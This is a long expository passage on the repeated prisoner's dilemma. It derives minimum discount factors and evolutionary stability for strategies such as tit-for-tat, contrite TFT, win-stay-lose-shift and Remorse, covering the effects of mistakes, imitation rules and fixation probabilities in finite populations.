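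In Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data, each increase of 1 in the normalised loss from cooperating with a defector (ℓ) is associated with an estimated 8 percentage points less first-round cooperation. The games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1, 0 and 4, 3, 2, 0 have the same normalised gain from defecting (g = 1), but ℓ is 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second, so the estimate suggests roughly 12 points less cooperation in the second. The tipping share is higher in the second game, which is consistent with this difference. Grim trigger's minimum is 1/2 in both games and gives no reason to expect a difference, while TFT's minimum is lower in the second game, which would suggest more cooperation there.

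In *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018) ran an experiment on how people respond when δ changes. They recruited 168 people for 14 sessions at Northwestern University, with payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0. The chance of another round was 1/8 in one half of each session and 7/8 in the other, so games lasted an average of 1.14 and eight rounds respectively. Each half had 25 rounds, and players changed partners after every game. Some sessions began with the short games and others with the long ones.

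| Order | Cooperation in the last round before the change | Cooperation in the first round after it |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 1/8, then δ = 7/8 | 18% | 55% |
| δ = 7/8, then δ = 1/8 | 48% | 40% |

Players began to cooperate as soon as the games became longer. When the games became shorter, cooperation fell only a little at first, then declined further as players gained experience. Most players in the short games settled on always defecting (ALLD), while most in the long games used conditionally cooperative strategies such as TFT and grim trigger.

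This experiment cannot distinguish between the two predictions, because δ was below both thresholds in the short games and above both in the long ones. In this game, the minimum δ for grim trigger is 0.25 and the risk-dominance threshold is 0.4. A test would need a δ between those values. At δ = 0.3, for example, cooperation is an equilibrium, but x* is 0.78, so a player would need to be at least 78% sure of meeting another conditional cooperator for TFT to be worth the risk.

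The results show that a very small x* is not enough to make nearly everyone cooperate. At δ = 7/8 the tipping share is 1/21, so TFT has the higher expected payoff for anyone who thinks that more than 5% of the others are playing it. Yet only 55% cooperated in the first round after the switch to long games. Most of these people had played only a few long games by the end, though, and a population may need many more to get to where x* implies it is heading.

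Some people also cooperate for reasons that neither threshold includes. Before the repeated games, each participant in Arechar and colleagues' experiment decided how much of 100 units of money to give a stranger. The 70% who gave something cooperated more than the others when δ was 1/8, but not when δ was 7/8. Generosity therefore seems to explain some of the cooperation that remains when defecting is the only equilibrium.

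Arechar and colleagues also summarise Dal Bó and Fréchette's earlier finding that, with experience, people learn to defect when cooperation is not an equilibrium but do not always learn to cooperate when it is. This fits a game with two basins of attraction, in which the outcome depends on how many people cooperate at the start.

A newer measure, intended to improve on x*, accounts for how strongly each basin draws the population in. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* adds up the speed of the replicator equation across each basin and divides cooperation's total by defection's. The paper predicts cooperation when this ratio reaches δ/(1 − δ), the expected number of later rounds. It tested this on pairs of q-learners, simple programs that learn by trial and error which move gives the highest payoff after each outcome. Their cooperation rates had a correlation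 of more than 0.8 with those of people playing under similar conditions.

For TFT or grim trigger against ALLD, however, the ratio works out as

(1 − 2x* + 2x*³ − x*⁴)/(2x*³ − x*⁴).

This quantity depends only on the tipping share, x*, and falls as x* rises, so on its own it ranks games in the same order as x*. Only its comparison with δ/(1 − δ) is new. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that comparison implies that cooperation starts at a δ of about 0.615, while the risk-dominance threshold is 0.6. An experiment would need a great many players to tell those two values apart, but could easily distinguish either from grim trigger's minimum of 0.5.

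## What do mistakes do to the minimum?

Rare mistakes hardly change the minimum discount factor of a strategy that can recover from them, but they change which strategies are stable. TFT is no longer a best reply to itself if players sometimes defect by accident, except in a donation game at one exact value of δ. A modified version called contrite TFT avoids this problem and keeps TFT's minimum of 2/3 with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Mistakes also break the tie between ALLC and the strategies that retaliate, so a cooperative strategy can be an ESS.

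### One accidental defection

Suppose two players have been cooperating and one of them defects by accident. The table shows the moves from that round on. The last two columns give the share of cooperative moves when every intended move has a 1% chance of going wrong.

| Both players use | Player who slips | Other player | Cooperation at δ = 0.9 | Cooperation at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | D C D C D | C D C D C | 92% | 66% |
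| Grim trigger | D D D D D | C D D D D | 84% | 34% |
| Contrite TFT | D C C C C | C D C C C | 98% | 98% |
| WSLS | D D C C C | C D C C C | 97% | 97% |

(Grim trigger here also counts a player's own defection, so the player who slips expects punishment and defects at once.)

When one of two TFT players slips, they take turns retaliating because each copies the other's last move. They average (T + S)/2 = 2.5 points a round instead of 3, until another slip either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. Patience makes this worse because a longer game leaves more time for a first slip and for the retaliation after it.

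In a game that never ends, two TFT players who sometimes make mistakes spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible outcomes. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives their average payoff as (R + S + T + P)/4, which is 2.25 in the example. This holds however rare the mistakes are, because rarer mistakes disrupt cooperation less often but also take longer to restore it. Sigmund considers a case in which only attempts to cooperate can fail, for example because a player who wants to donate has run out of money. No mistake can then end mutual defection, so two TFT players eventually defect in every round.

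### TFT after every history

A strategy that copes with mistakes must be a best reply to itself after a mistake as well as before one. TFT's next move depends only on the last round, so there are four situations to check. In each, a player can follow TFT, or make the opposite move once and then follow TFT.

| Last round (own move, other's move) | TFT's next move | Payoffs from following TFT | Payoffs from making the opposite move | Following TFT is best if |
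|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | C | R R R R … | T S T S … | δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) |
| C, D | D | T S T S … | R R R R … | δ ≤ (T − R)/(R − S) |
| D, C | C | S T S T … | P P P P … | δ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P) |
| D, D | D | P P P P … | S T S T … | δ ≤ (P − S)/(T − P) |

The top row gives the alternator bound from the error-free proof. The row below it compares the same two payoff streams with the roles reversed, so it gives the reverse inequality. Players patient enough not to start alternating defections are also patient enough to prefer ignoring the other player's slip. At δ = 0.9, retaliating after a slip is worth 26.3 points and ignoring it is worth 30.

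The bottom two rows concern a player who has just defected. Cooperating while the other player retaliates gives S + δT over the next two rounds, and defecting again gives P + δP. Cooperating gives at least as much if δ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P), but after mutual defection TFT requires δ ≤ (P − S)/(T − P).

TFT is therefore a best reply to itself after every history only if

δ = (T − R)/(R − S) = (P − S)/(T − P).

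Kalai and colleagues derived these two conditions in 1988. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they require δ to equal both 2/3 and 1/4, so no δ satisfies both. The two fractions are equal only when T − R = P − S, which makes the game a donation game, and δ must then equal c/b. At that value, a player who withholds a donation gains exactly as much as they later lose. Every sequence of moves is then a best reply to TFT, so TFT is stable only in the sense that no other strategy does better.

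Kalai and colleagues proved that the same problem affects every pure strategy that responds only to the other player's moves. Suppose Bob uses such a strategy and Ann may use any strategy. After two histories in which Ann made the same moves but Bob made different ones, Bob will respond to Ann in the same way, so Ann's best replies must earn her the same future payoff in both cases.

If this is true for a whole range of Ann's discount factors, the payoffs must match in every round, not just in total. Since the four payoffs are all different, the moves must match too. Bob's past moves therefore have no effect on what happens next, so he gains nothing by cooperating and should always defect. Ann should then always defect as well. A strategy that doesn't depend on the player's own past moves responds the same way to an unprovoked defection as to a deserved punishment, so it cannot sustain cooperation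 that survives mistakes over a range of δ.

### Mistakes break ties

Tit-for-tat (TFT) ties with always-cooperate (ALLC) only when nobody makes a mistake. If any move can go wrong, every finite history of play can occur. So a mutant that differs from the resident strategy after even one history will sometimes move differently, which usually changes its payoff.

Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that mistakes allow a pure strategy to be an ESS. The strategy must be the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Any mutant that departs from it after some history then does worse whenever that history occurs. This is consistent with Boyd's earlier argument with Lorberbaum, which relied on mutants that differ from the resident only after histories that never occur.

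Boyd showed that ALLD and a modified version of TFT meet the condition. Ordinary TFT does not. When δ is above 2/3 in the example, mistakes break the tie between TFT and ALLC in ALLC's favour, because ALLC players restore cooperation after a mistake, while TFT players keep retaliating against each other. ALLC therefore spreads in a TFT population through selection as well as drift.

Sigmund worked out how TFT, ALLC and ALLD evolve under the replicator equation in the donation game when players make mistakes. With b = 3c, δ = 0.9 and a 1% chance of error in each move, his formulas give two possible outcomes for a population that starts with all three strategies. If TFT's share is below about 7%, ALLD takes over. If it is higher, the three shares keep cycling and no strategy dies out. ALLC players spread among TFT players, ALLD players then exploit the ALLC players, and TFT recovers as ALLC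 becomes scarce. Over a full cycle the population averages 57% ALLC, 38% TFT and 5% ALLD.

### Contrite tit for tat

In contrite TFT, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, each player has a *standing*, good or bad, that starts out good. A defection is justified only if the defector was in good standing and the other player was in bad standing. A player who defects without justification falls into bad standing and regains good standing by cooperating. A contrite TFT player defects when it would be justified and otherwise cooperates.

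If Ann defects against Bob by mistake, she falls into bad standing. In the next round Bob defects, which is justified, and Ann cooperates. Both are then in good standing and resume cooperation.

To find the minimum δ, suppose Bob uses contrite TFT and consider what Ann should do in each situation.

**Equal standing.** Bob cooperates. If Ann cooperates too, both earn R in every round. If Ann defects and then makes amends, Ann earns T and S before cooperation resumes. Cooperating is better if R + δR ≥ T + δS, or

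δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

**Only Ann is in bad standing.** Bob defects. By cooperating, Ann earns S now and R in every later round. If Ann keeps defecting, Bob does too, and Ann earns P in every round. Cooperating is better if S + δR/(1 − δ) ≥ P/(1 − δ), or

δ ≥ (P − S)/(R − S).

**Only Bob is in bad standing.** Bob cooperates to regain good standing. Both players will be in good standing next round whatever Ann does, so Ann should defect and take T instead of R.

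Contrite TFT's minimum is therefore

max{(T − R)/(R − S), (P − S)/(R − S)}.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the bounds are 2/3 and 1/3, so the minimum is 2/3, the same as for ordinary TFT without mistakes. In the donation game both bounds are c/b. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, contrition raises the minimum from TFT's 1/2 to 2/3, because an offender gives up 2 points to make amends.

When δ is strictly above this minimum, the prescribed move is strictly better in all three situations. These situations cover every possible history, so contrite TFT meets Boyd's condition and is an ESS if mistakes are rare enough. Boerlijst and colleagues describe contrite TFT as always evolutionarily stable, but they mainly consider δ close to 1. If 2R > T + S, both bounds are below 1, so a high enough δ exists.

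These minimums assume that mistakes are extremely rare. If every intended move in the example has a 1% chance of going wrong, contrite TFT's minimum rises from 0.667 to about 0.674, and grim trigger's from 0.50 to about 0.51.

Selection protects contrite TFT from ALLC only weakly. ALLC does worse than contrite TFT only after its partner defects by mistake, when it earns R in the next round instead of T. At δ = 0.9 with 1% mistakes, an ALLC player scores about 0.17 points less, out of nearly 30. Under the replicator equation, ALLC dies out however small the difference is, but in a finite population chance can outweigh the difference. Sigmund treats the two strategies as equally successful and warns that ALLC can drift in and allow ALLD to invade.

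Contrite TFT also relies on both players agreeing about what happened. If Ann mistakenly thinks that Bob defected, she punishes him. Bob believes he did nothing wrong, so he punishes Ann, and they take turns defecting just as two TFT players would. A newcomer also can't reliably work out the players' standing from a few recent rounds, because if both have been defecting, those rounds may not show who started it.

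### Win-stay, lose-shift

WSLS restores cooperation without tracking standing. Both players cooperate if they made the same move in the previous round and defect if they made different moves. A slip is therefore followed by one round of mutual defection and then cooperation.

Suppose a player defects against WSLS while both would otherwise have cooperated. The defector earns T, then P in the punishment round, and then R again. Cooperating throughout gives R in each of those rounds, so it is better if

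R + δR ≥ T + δP,

which gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

In the punishment round, cooperating would earn S instead of P and lead to another round of punishment, so defecting, as WSLS does, is best at any δ.

In the donation game, the minimum δ for WSLS is c/(b − c), which is below 1 only if b is more than 2c. With payoffs of 15, 10, 0 and −5, it is 1/2, compared with 1/3 for grim trigger. WSLS needs a higher δ because its punishment lasts only one round.

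With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, WSLS's minimum is exactly 1, so it is not stable in any game that might end. It fails by a small margin when players are very patient. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* reports average payoffs that match this example, for an undiscounted game with an error rate of 0.1%. WSLS players earn 2.995 points a round against each other, and an ALLD player earns 2.999 against them. Lowering T from 5 to 4 reduces WSLS's minimum to 1/2.

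Where WSLS is stable, it resists ALLC much more strongly than contrite TFT does. A WSLS player who defects by mistake against an ALLC player earns T, and so keeps defecting until another mistake occurs. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, δ = 0.9 and 1% mistakes, an ALLC player in a WSLS population earns about 3.5 points less than the others, out of 29, compared with only 0.09 points less in a contrite TFT population. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) first reported that WSLS, which they called Pavlov, was unexpectedly successful in evolutionary simulations.

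Few other simple strategies combine stability with recovery from mistakes. Sixteen non-random rules respond only to the last round. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* finds that only three of them keep cooperating with themselves almost all the time when mistakes are rare and the game is very long: ALLC, WSLS and a rule that defects only after mutual defection. Of these, only WSLS can be a best reply to itself, which in the donation game requires b ≥ 2c.

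A strategy can be evolutionarily stable without restoring cooperation after a mistake. *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* proves that exactly three strategies with a one-round memory are evolutionarily stable when small errors are unavoidable: WSLS, ALLD and a version of grim trigger. A grim trigger population can therefore resist every mutant even though its members defect for most of a long game.

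WSLS also depends on the players moving at the same time. Sigmund shows that if they take turns, one slip leaves two WSLS players repeating a cycle of two defections and one cooperation. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds that in the alternating game with errors, none of the stable cooperative strategies with a similarly short memory is an ESS. Contrite TFT works equally well whether players move at the same time or take turns.

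### Recovery at the lowest possible δ

Boerlijst and colleagues also introduced a strategy called Remorse, which suits games where the temptation is too high for WSLS. It uses the same rules of standing as contrite TFT, but cooperates only if the player is in bad standing or both players cooperated in the last round. Starting with the slip, the player who slipped plays D C D C and the partner plays C D D C. Both then continue to cooperate.

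A player who defects against Remorse and then makes amends earns T, S and P instead of three rounds of R. Cooperating is better if

T − R ≤ δ(R − S) + δ²(R − P).

In the example, this condition is 2 ≤ 3δ + 2δ², which holds when δ ≥ 1/2. A player in bad standing must also prefer making amends to defecting forever, which requires the same minimum δ.

Remorse also requires that a player in good standing prefer punishing an offender to cooperating. Punishing earns T and then P, whereas cooperating earns R twice, so the condition is T + δP ≥ R + δR. This condition is the reverse of the one for WSLS, and with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it holds strictly at every δ below 1.

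Remorse's minimum in the example is therefore 1/2, the same as grim trigger's. No pure strategy that cooperates with itself can have a lower minimum, even without mistakes. A strategy can therefore recover from accidents without requiring more patience. However, Remorse, like contrite TFT, fails if players misperceive each other's moves.

Boerlijst and colleagues simulated which strategies with standing emerge when mutants keep appearing. They used R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, no discounting and an error rate of 0.1%. For each value of T, they did 100 runs, all starting with only ALLD players.

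| Final population | Runs at T = 5.5 | Runs at T = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrite TFT or similar strategies | 79 | 71 |
| Remorse or similar strategies | 21 | 0 |
| WSLS or similar strategies | 0 | 20 |
| "Weakling" or similar strategies | 0 | 9 |

Weakling cooperates only when in bad standing, so two such players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection and average 2 points. At T = 5, contrite TFT and its close relatives were again the most common result. Boerlijst and colleagues attribute contrite TFT's advantage over Remorse to its larger number of near-equivalent mutants. Their results therefore depend on how many rules behave alike as well as on which rules are stable.

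### How much can generous TFT forgive?

Generous TFT overlooks each defection with probability q, so when both players use it, a run of retaliation soon ends by chance. But this forgiveness also reduces the expected punishment for deliberate defection.

Consider a player who defects once against generous TFT and then returns to cooperation. The defector gains T − R. In the next round, the other player retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the defector R − S. Cooperation is better if

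T − R ≤ δ(1 − q)(R − S).

Defecting for ever gives the same condition with T − P in place of R − S. Both conditions hold if

q ≤ 1 − (TFT's minimum)/δ.

In the donation game, this gives a limit of 1 − c/(δb). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, players can overlook at most 26% of defections at δ = 0.9. The limit approaches one third as δ approaches 1. When 1% of moves go wrong, overlooking 26% of defections at δ = 0.9 raises cooperation from 92% to 97%.

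The same condition implies that forgiveness raises the minimum δ. If a player overlooks a fraction q of defections, δ must be at least TFT's minimum divided by 1 − q. Overlooking one defection in five raises the minimum in the example from 0.67 to 0.83.

This protects generous TFT from defectors but does not make it an ESS. In the donation game, each donation costs c and raises the chance that the other player donates next time from q to 1, which is worth δb(1 − q). If q is below the limit, donating is worthwhile in every round, even just after the other player has defected. ALLC then earns more than generous TFT whenever mistakes occur.

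If q is exactly at the limit, donating and withholding are equally good after every history, so every strategy is a best reply to generous TFT, including generous TFT itself. The exact δ that Kalai and colleagues found for TFT is the case q = 0. A population could satisfy the condition at a higher δ by becoming more forgiving, but it would have to adjust q precisely, and donating and withholding would still be equally good.

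Sigmund describes simulations in which players start with random reactions to the other player's last move and imitate those who do better. Strategies close to ALLD usually spread at first. Those close to TFT then often replace them, and generous TFT finally replaces TFT. Generous TFT cannot displace ALLD by itself, so TFT has to displace ALLD first.

### Forgiveness and the basin of attraction

An ESS may withstand only tiny invasions. In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Pujals (2012) used the replicator equation to study which strategies can withstand larger invasions when players are patient and each intended move has a small probability of going wrong.

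They define a strategy as having a *uniformly large basin of attraction* if the population always returns to it when the invaders' combined share is below some fixed level, such as 5%. The same level has to work for every finite set of invading strategies, and for every δ close enough to 1 and every small enough error rate.

ALLD does not have this property, because the tipping share that TFT needs to displace it approaches zero as δ approaches 1.

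Grim trigger fails for almost the same reason. Dal Bó and Pujals compare it with a mutant that behaves identically except that it ignores mutual defection in the first round. If both players defect by mistake in that round, two mutants cooperate from the second round on, while two grim trigger players defect for ever. A mutant paired with a grim trigger player cooperates in the second round, is exploited, and then defects.

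If both players slip in the first round, the mutant therefore plays like grim trigger afterwards and the original grim trigger player plays like ALLD. When mistakes are rare, the mutant needs about the same share to spread as TFT needs against ALLD, and that share also shrinks towards zero. The mutant could spread very slowly, though, because with a 1% error rate both players slip in the first round of only one game in 10,000, and the two strategies earn the same in all the others.

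Dal Bó and Pujals extend the argument to any strategy that, after some history, defects forever regardless of what the other player does. Mistakes thus reverse part of Bendor and Swistak's conclusion, which placed grim trigger among the strategies that withstand the largest invasions.

WSLS does have a uniformly large basin if

2R > T + P.

This is also the condition for WSLS's minimum discount factor to be below 1. When it holds, a player who exploits WSLS earns T and then at most P, which is less in total than cooperating in both rounds would earn. The proof requires mistakes to become rare faster than δ approaches 1, so that even a long game seldom contains one. The result for grim trigger does not need this restriction.

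With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, 2R and T + P are both 6, so the theorem just fails to apply. Dal Bó and Pujals show that a longer punishment solves the problem for any prisoner's dilemma with 2R > T + S. The punishment must be long enough that

nR > T + (n − 1)P

for some number of rounds n. In the example n = 3 is enough, since 9 is more than 7. This means one defection followed by two rounds of punishment. If both players defect for two rounds after making different moves, deterring a deliberate defection requires δ + δ² ≥ 1, or a δ of at least about 0.62.

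The basin of WSLS is "uniformly large" in the sense that no combination of rivals can reduce it to almost nothing, which distinguishes WSLS from other strategies. Its basin can still be smaller than another strategy's in a particular contest. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and δ close to 1, WSLS withstands ALLD only if defectors make up less than half the population, while TFT can recover from a far larger share of ALLD.

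Checking rivals one at a time would not establish this. Dal Bó and Pujals construct three strategies, one of which defeats either of the others alone from almost any starting share of the population. When it faces both together, it loses unless it starts with nearly the whole population. The two rivals do badly against it but well against each other.

They also prove a theorem about *symmetric* strategies. A symmetric strategy responds in the same way whichever player made which move, so two players who use it always intend the same move. If such a strategy has a uniformly large basin, two players using it must return to nearly full cooperation after any history, provided that they are patient and mistakes are rare enough. WSLS is symmetric, but TFT and contrite TFT are not, so the theorem does not cover those two.

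### Thresholds compared

The table gives each strategy's minimum for the main example and for the donation game with b = 3c. The last column shows whether the strategy is an ESS above its minimum when mistakes are possible but rare.

| Strategy | Condition on δ | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 15, 10, 0, −5 | ESS with rare mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | none | any δ | any δ | yes |
| Grim trigger | at least (T − R)/(T − P) | 1/2 | 1/3 | yes, but one slip ends cooperation |
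| TFT, if nobody slips | at least the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S) | 2/3 | 1/3 | no |
| TFT, after every history | equal to both (T − R)/(R − S) and (P − S)/(T − P) | never | exactly 1/3 | no |
| Generous TFT, overlooking one defection in five | at least TFT's minimum divided by 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.42 | no |
| Contrite TFT | at least the larger of (T − R)/(R − S) and (P − S)/(R − S) | 2/3 | 1/3 | yes |
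| Remorse | the three conditions given above | 1/2 | exactly 1/2 | only in the first game |
| WSLS | at least (T − R)/(R − P) | none below 1 | 1/2 | only in the second game |

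## What changes when finite populations learn by imitation?

In a very large population, the minimum discount factors are the same whether strategies spread by reproduction or by imitation, but they are higher in a small population. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, TFT's minimum is 2/3 in a very large population, about 0.72 in a population of ten and 0.875 in a population of three.

In finite populations, cooperation can also start in a way that the replicator equation rules out. A lone TFT player scores less than the defectors around it, so selection works against it. But a few chance imitations can push TFT past the tipping share, above which it scores more than ALLD.

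### Two imitation rules

Under Sigmund's imitation rule, known as *proportional imitation*, a player (the learner) copies only a better-paid role model, with a probability proportional to the gap in payoffs. Under the *Fermi rule*, which has the same form as an equation in statistical physics, the learner switches with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the role model's payoff minus the learner's. The number β is the *intensity of selection*. At β = 0 payoffs have no influence and the learner switches half the time. At a very high β the learner nearly always copies a better-paid player and almost never a worse-paid one. In between, players sometimes copy somebody who is doing worse. If payoffs are totals for a whole game and β = 0.1, a learner copies a role model who is 10 points ahead with probability 73%, and one who is 10 points behind with probability 27%.

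In a large population, proportional imitation gives the replicator equation. With only TFT and ALLD, where x is TFT's share and Δ its average payoff minus ALLD's, that equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ,

where x(1 − x) reflects how often learners meet role models who use the other strategy. Under the Fermi rule, what counts is the probability that an ALLD player copies a TFT player minus the probability of the reverse. This difference is tanh(βΔ/2), so

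dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(βΔ/2).

Since tanh(z) has the same sign as z and is zero only at z = 0, both equations have the same rest points (0, 1 and the tipping share x*) and move the population in the same direction everywhere else. A population of TFT players therefore resists ALLD at the same values of δ under either rule. The same argument applies to TFT and the alternator, so TFT's minimum δ is still 2/3.

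The replicator equation and the Fermi rule differ only in the speed of change. At δ = 0.9, a few ALLD players in a TFT population score 16 points less than the majority, while a few TFT players in an ALLD population score 1 point less. The ALLD minority therefore shrinks 16 times as fast as the TFT minority under the replicator equation, and about 13 times as fast under the Fermi rule with β = 0.1.

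With three or more strategies, the imitation rule can change the outcome as well as the speed. In Boyd and Lorberbaum's example, tit for two tats becomes only slightly more common at a moderate β, because its payoff advantage over TFT shrinks as suspicious TFT dies out. If β and the population were both infinite, tit for two tats would replace TFT completely, because suspicious TFT would never quite disappear and even the smallest advantage would be enough.

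### Why small populations need more patience

In a population of N players who all play one another, a lone mutant I meets N − 1 residents. Each resident J meets the mutant and N − 2 other residents. The mutant scores less than the residents if

V(I, J) < [V(J, I) + (N − 2)V(J, J)]/(N − 1).

When N is large, the single game against the mutant hardly affects a resident's average, and the condition reduces to the usual comparison between V(I, J) and V(J, J). When N is small, the mutant can outscore the residents by lowering their scores as well as by raising its own.

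Moving V(J, I) to the left side gives

V(I, J) − V(J, I)/(N − 1) < V(J, J)(N − 2)/(N − 1).

The left side is what the mutant would earn if 1/(N − 1) of the other player's payoff were subtracted from its own in each round. In a population of ten, this turns payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 into 5, 2.67, 0.89 and −0.56. The proof of TFT's minimum works as before with the adjusted payoffs, because TFT still responds only to the mutant's last move, so ALLD and the alternator remain the only mutants to check.

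In the example, the alternator scores less than TFT if

δ > (2N + 1)/(3N − 1),

and ALLD does if

δ > (2N + 1)/(4N − 3).

In any population of three or more, the alternator's bound is higher than ALLD's. With two players, both bounds equal 1. TFT cannot resist ALLD at any δ in that case, because ALLD always scores more than its only partner.

### Can a single TFT player take over?

If nobody ever tries a new strategy, a finite population of TFT and ALLD players who imitate by the Fermi rule eventually becomes all TFT or all ALLD. The *fixation probability*, ρ, is the chance that TFT spreads from a single player to everyone in a population of defectors.

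To calculate it, let h(i) be the chance that TFT takes over when i players are using it, so that h(0) = 0 and h(N) = 1. Let Δ(i) be TFT's lead over ALLD at that point, which is negative if TFT is behind. Each imitation changes i by at most one. Under the Fermi rule, a step down is e^(−βΔ(i)) times as likely as a step up, which means that

h(i + 1) − h(i) = e^(−βΔ(i)) × [h(i) − h(i − 1)].

Each increase in the chance of takeover is therefore a known multiple of the one before. The first increase is ρ itself, and all N increases must add up to 1, so

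ρ = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ(1)) + e^(−β[Δ(1) + Δ(2)]) + …),

where the last exponent contains all the leads up to Δ(N − 1).

If β is zero, each of the N terms in the denominator is 1, so ρ is 1/N. This makes sense because everyone's strategy will eventually trace back to one of today's N players, and without selection each is equally likely to be that player. If ρ is above 1/N, selection helps TFT overall, even though it works against TFT at first.

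The table uses δ = 0.9 and β = 0.1.

| Population | Chance that a lone TFT player takes over | Compared with 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.96 times |
| 10 | 0.19 | 1.9 times |
| 100 | 0.044 | 4.4 times |
| 1,000 | 0.0008 | 0.8 times |
| 10,000 | almost zero | almost zero |

In a population of three, each defector's first-round gain from exploiting the TFT player strongly affects the scores. In a population of 100, TFT has to spread by chance to eight players before it outscores ALLD, compared with about 590 in a population of 10,000.

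Martin Nowak and colleagues discovered this advantage of intermediate population sizes in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, using a different process, the *Moran process*. In it, a player reproduces with a probability proportional to fitness, and the offspring replaces a randomly chosen player. They also showed that if residents do strictly better against one another than a mutant does against them, then for any fixed intensity of selection, the mutant's chance of taking over approaches zero as the population grows. The replicator equation describes the limit of an infinite population.

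A single TFT player can take over a population of defectors even when mistakes occur. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives a fixation probability of 0.013 in a population of 100, slightly above the 1/100 for a neutral strategy. The advantage is small because mistakes reduce the average payoff between two TFT players to halfway between the payoffs for full cooperation and full defection.

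These results require players to occasionally copy someone who is doing worse. With δ = 0.9 and N = 100, a lone TFT player averages 9 points and each defector about 10.04. If players used proportional imitation and compared these averages, nobody would copy the TFT player, so its chance of taking over would be zero. The two imitation rules lead to the same stable populations when N is very large, but only the Fermi rule allows a single cooperator's strategy to begin to spread.

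### The one-third law

When selection is weak (β close to zero), there is a simple test for whether ρ is above 1/N. Each exponential in the formula for ρ is then approximately 1 minus β times a sum of leads. Δ(1) appears in N − 1 of these sums, Δ(2) in N − 2, and so on. Selection therefore favours a takeover by TFT if

(N − 1)Δ(1) + (N − 2)Δ(2) + … + Δ(N − 1) > 0.

The early leads get the most weight because TFT has to pass through those stages to reach any later one.

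TFT's lead grows by the same amount with each additional TFT player, so the weighted average of the leads equals the lead at the weighted average of i. That average of i is (N + 1)/3, so selection favours the takeover if TFT would outscore ALLD when (N + 1)/3 players were using it. In a large population this is one third of the players, which gives the *one-third law*: selection favours a lone TFT player's takeover if the tipping share x* is below 1/3.

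Nowak and colleagues proved this for the Moran process, which gives the same condition when selection is weak. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they found that games must last on average more than 10.5 rounds if there are three players, 6.75 rounds if there are four and 3 rounds in a large population. Since the average length is 1/(1 − δ), these figures correspond to discount factors of about 0.905, 0.852 and 2/3. For any population of at least three, the requirement is

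δ > (4N + 7)/(6N + 3).

The table compares this with what TFT needs to outscore a single mutant once it is established.

| Population | A lone ALLD player scores less than TFT if δ is above | A lone alternator scores less than TFT if δ is above | Weak selection favours a lone TFT player replacing ALLD if δ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.778 | 0.875 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 0.692 | 0.818 | 0.852 |
| 10 | 0.568 | 0.724 | 0.746 |
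| 100 | 0.506 | 0.672 | 0.675 |
| Very large | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The last two columns meet at 2/3 only because of the payoffs in this example. In general, the one-third law requires

δ > [T − R + 2(P − S)]/(T + P − 2S).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, selection favors the spread of cooperation from a single player only if δ is above 0.6, while tit-for-tat (TFT) can be stable once δ reaches 1/3. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, these thresholds are 5/6 and 1/2. Between the two thresholds, cooperation can therefore be stable in a population that already cooperates, even though selection would oppose its spread from a single player.

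### What counts as stable in a finite population?

A strategy can replace another despite starting at a disadvantage, so Nowak and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of an ESS for finite populations. A lone mutant must score less than the residents, and its chance of taking over must be below 1/N.

At δ = 0.9, ALLD meets the first requirement for stability against TFT, that selection opposes invasion, in a population of any size. Under weak selection, it fails the second, that selection opposes replacement, in populations of four or more players at δ = 0.9 and ten or more at δ = 0.75. ALLD can therefore be an ESS by the traditional definition even when selection favors the spread of TFT from a single player to the whole population.

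TFT does not meet the new definition either. ALLC and TFT earn the same payoff in a population containing only those two strategies, so a lone ALLC player takes over with probability 1/N, while the definition requires a probability below 1/N.

Some mutants also have a better than neutral chance of replacing TFT at values of δ above 2/3, including those that defect in the first round to recognise one another. At δ = 0.7, such a mutant earns about 7.3 points against a TFT player, while two TFT players earn 10 each against one another. But two of these mutants earn 8 points each against one another, while TFT earns about 2.3 against them. They outscore TFT once they make up 32% of the population, which is less than one third. In a large population under weak selection, δ must exceed 5/7, or about 0.714, before selection opposes their takeover.

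### Cycles of cooperation and defection

The calculations so far follow one mutant until its strategy takes over or disappears, but over a longer period new mutants keep arriving. If mutation is rare enough, the population almost always settles on one strategy before the next mutant appears. The population then moves from one uniform state to another, and the fixation probabilities determine how often each move occurs. Fudenberg and Imhof (2008) analyse a broad class of imitation processes this way, including the Moran process. As mutation becomes rarer, the proportion of time the population spends at each strategy approaches a unique limit.

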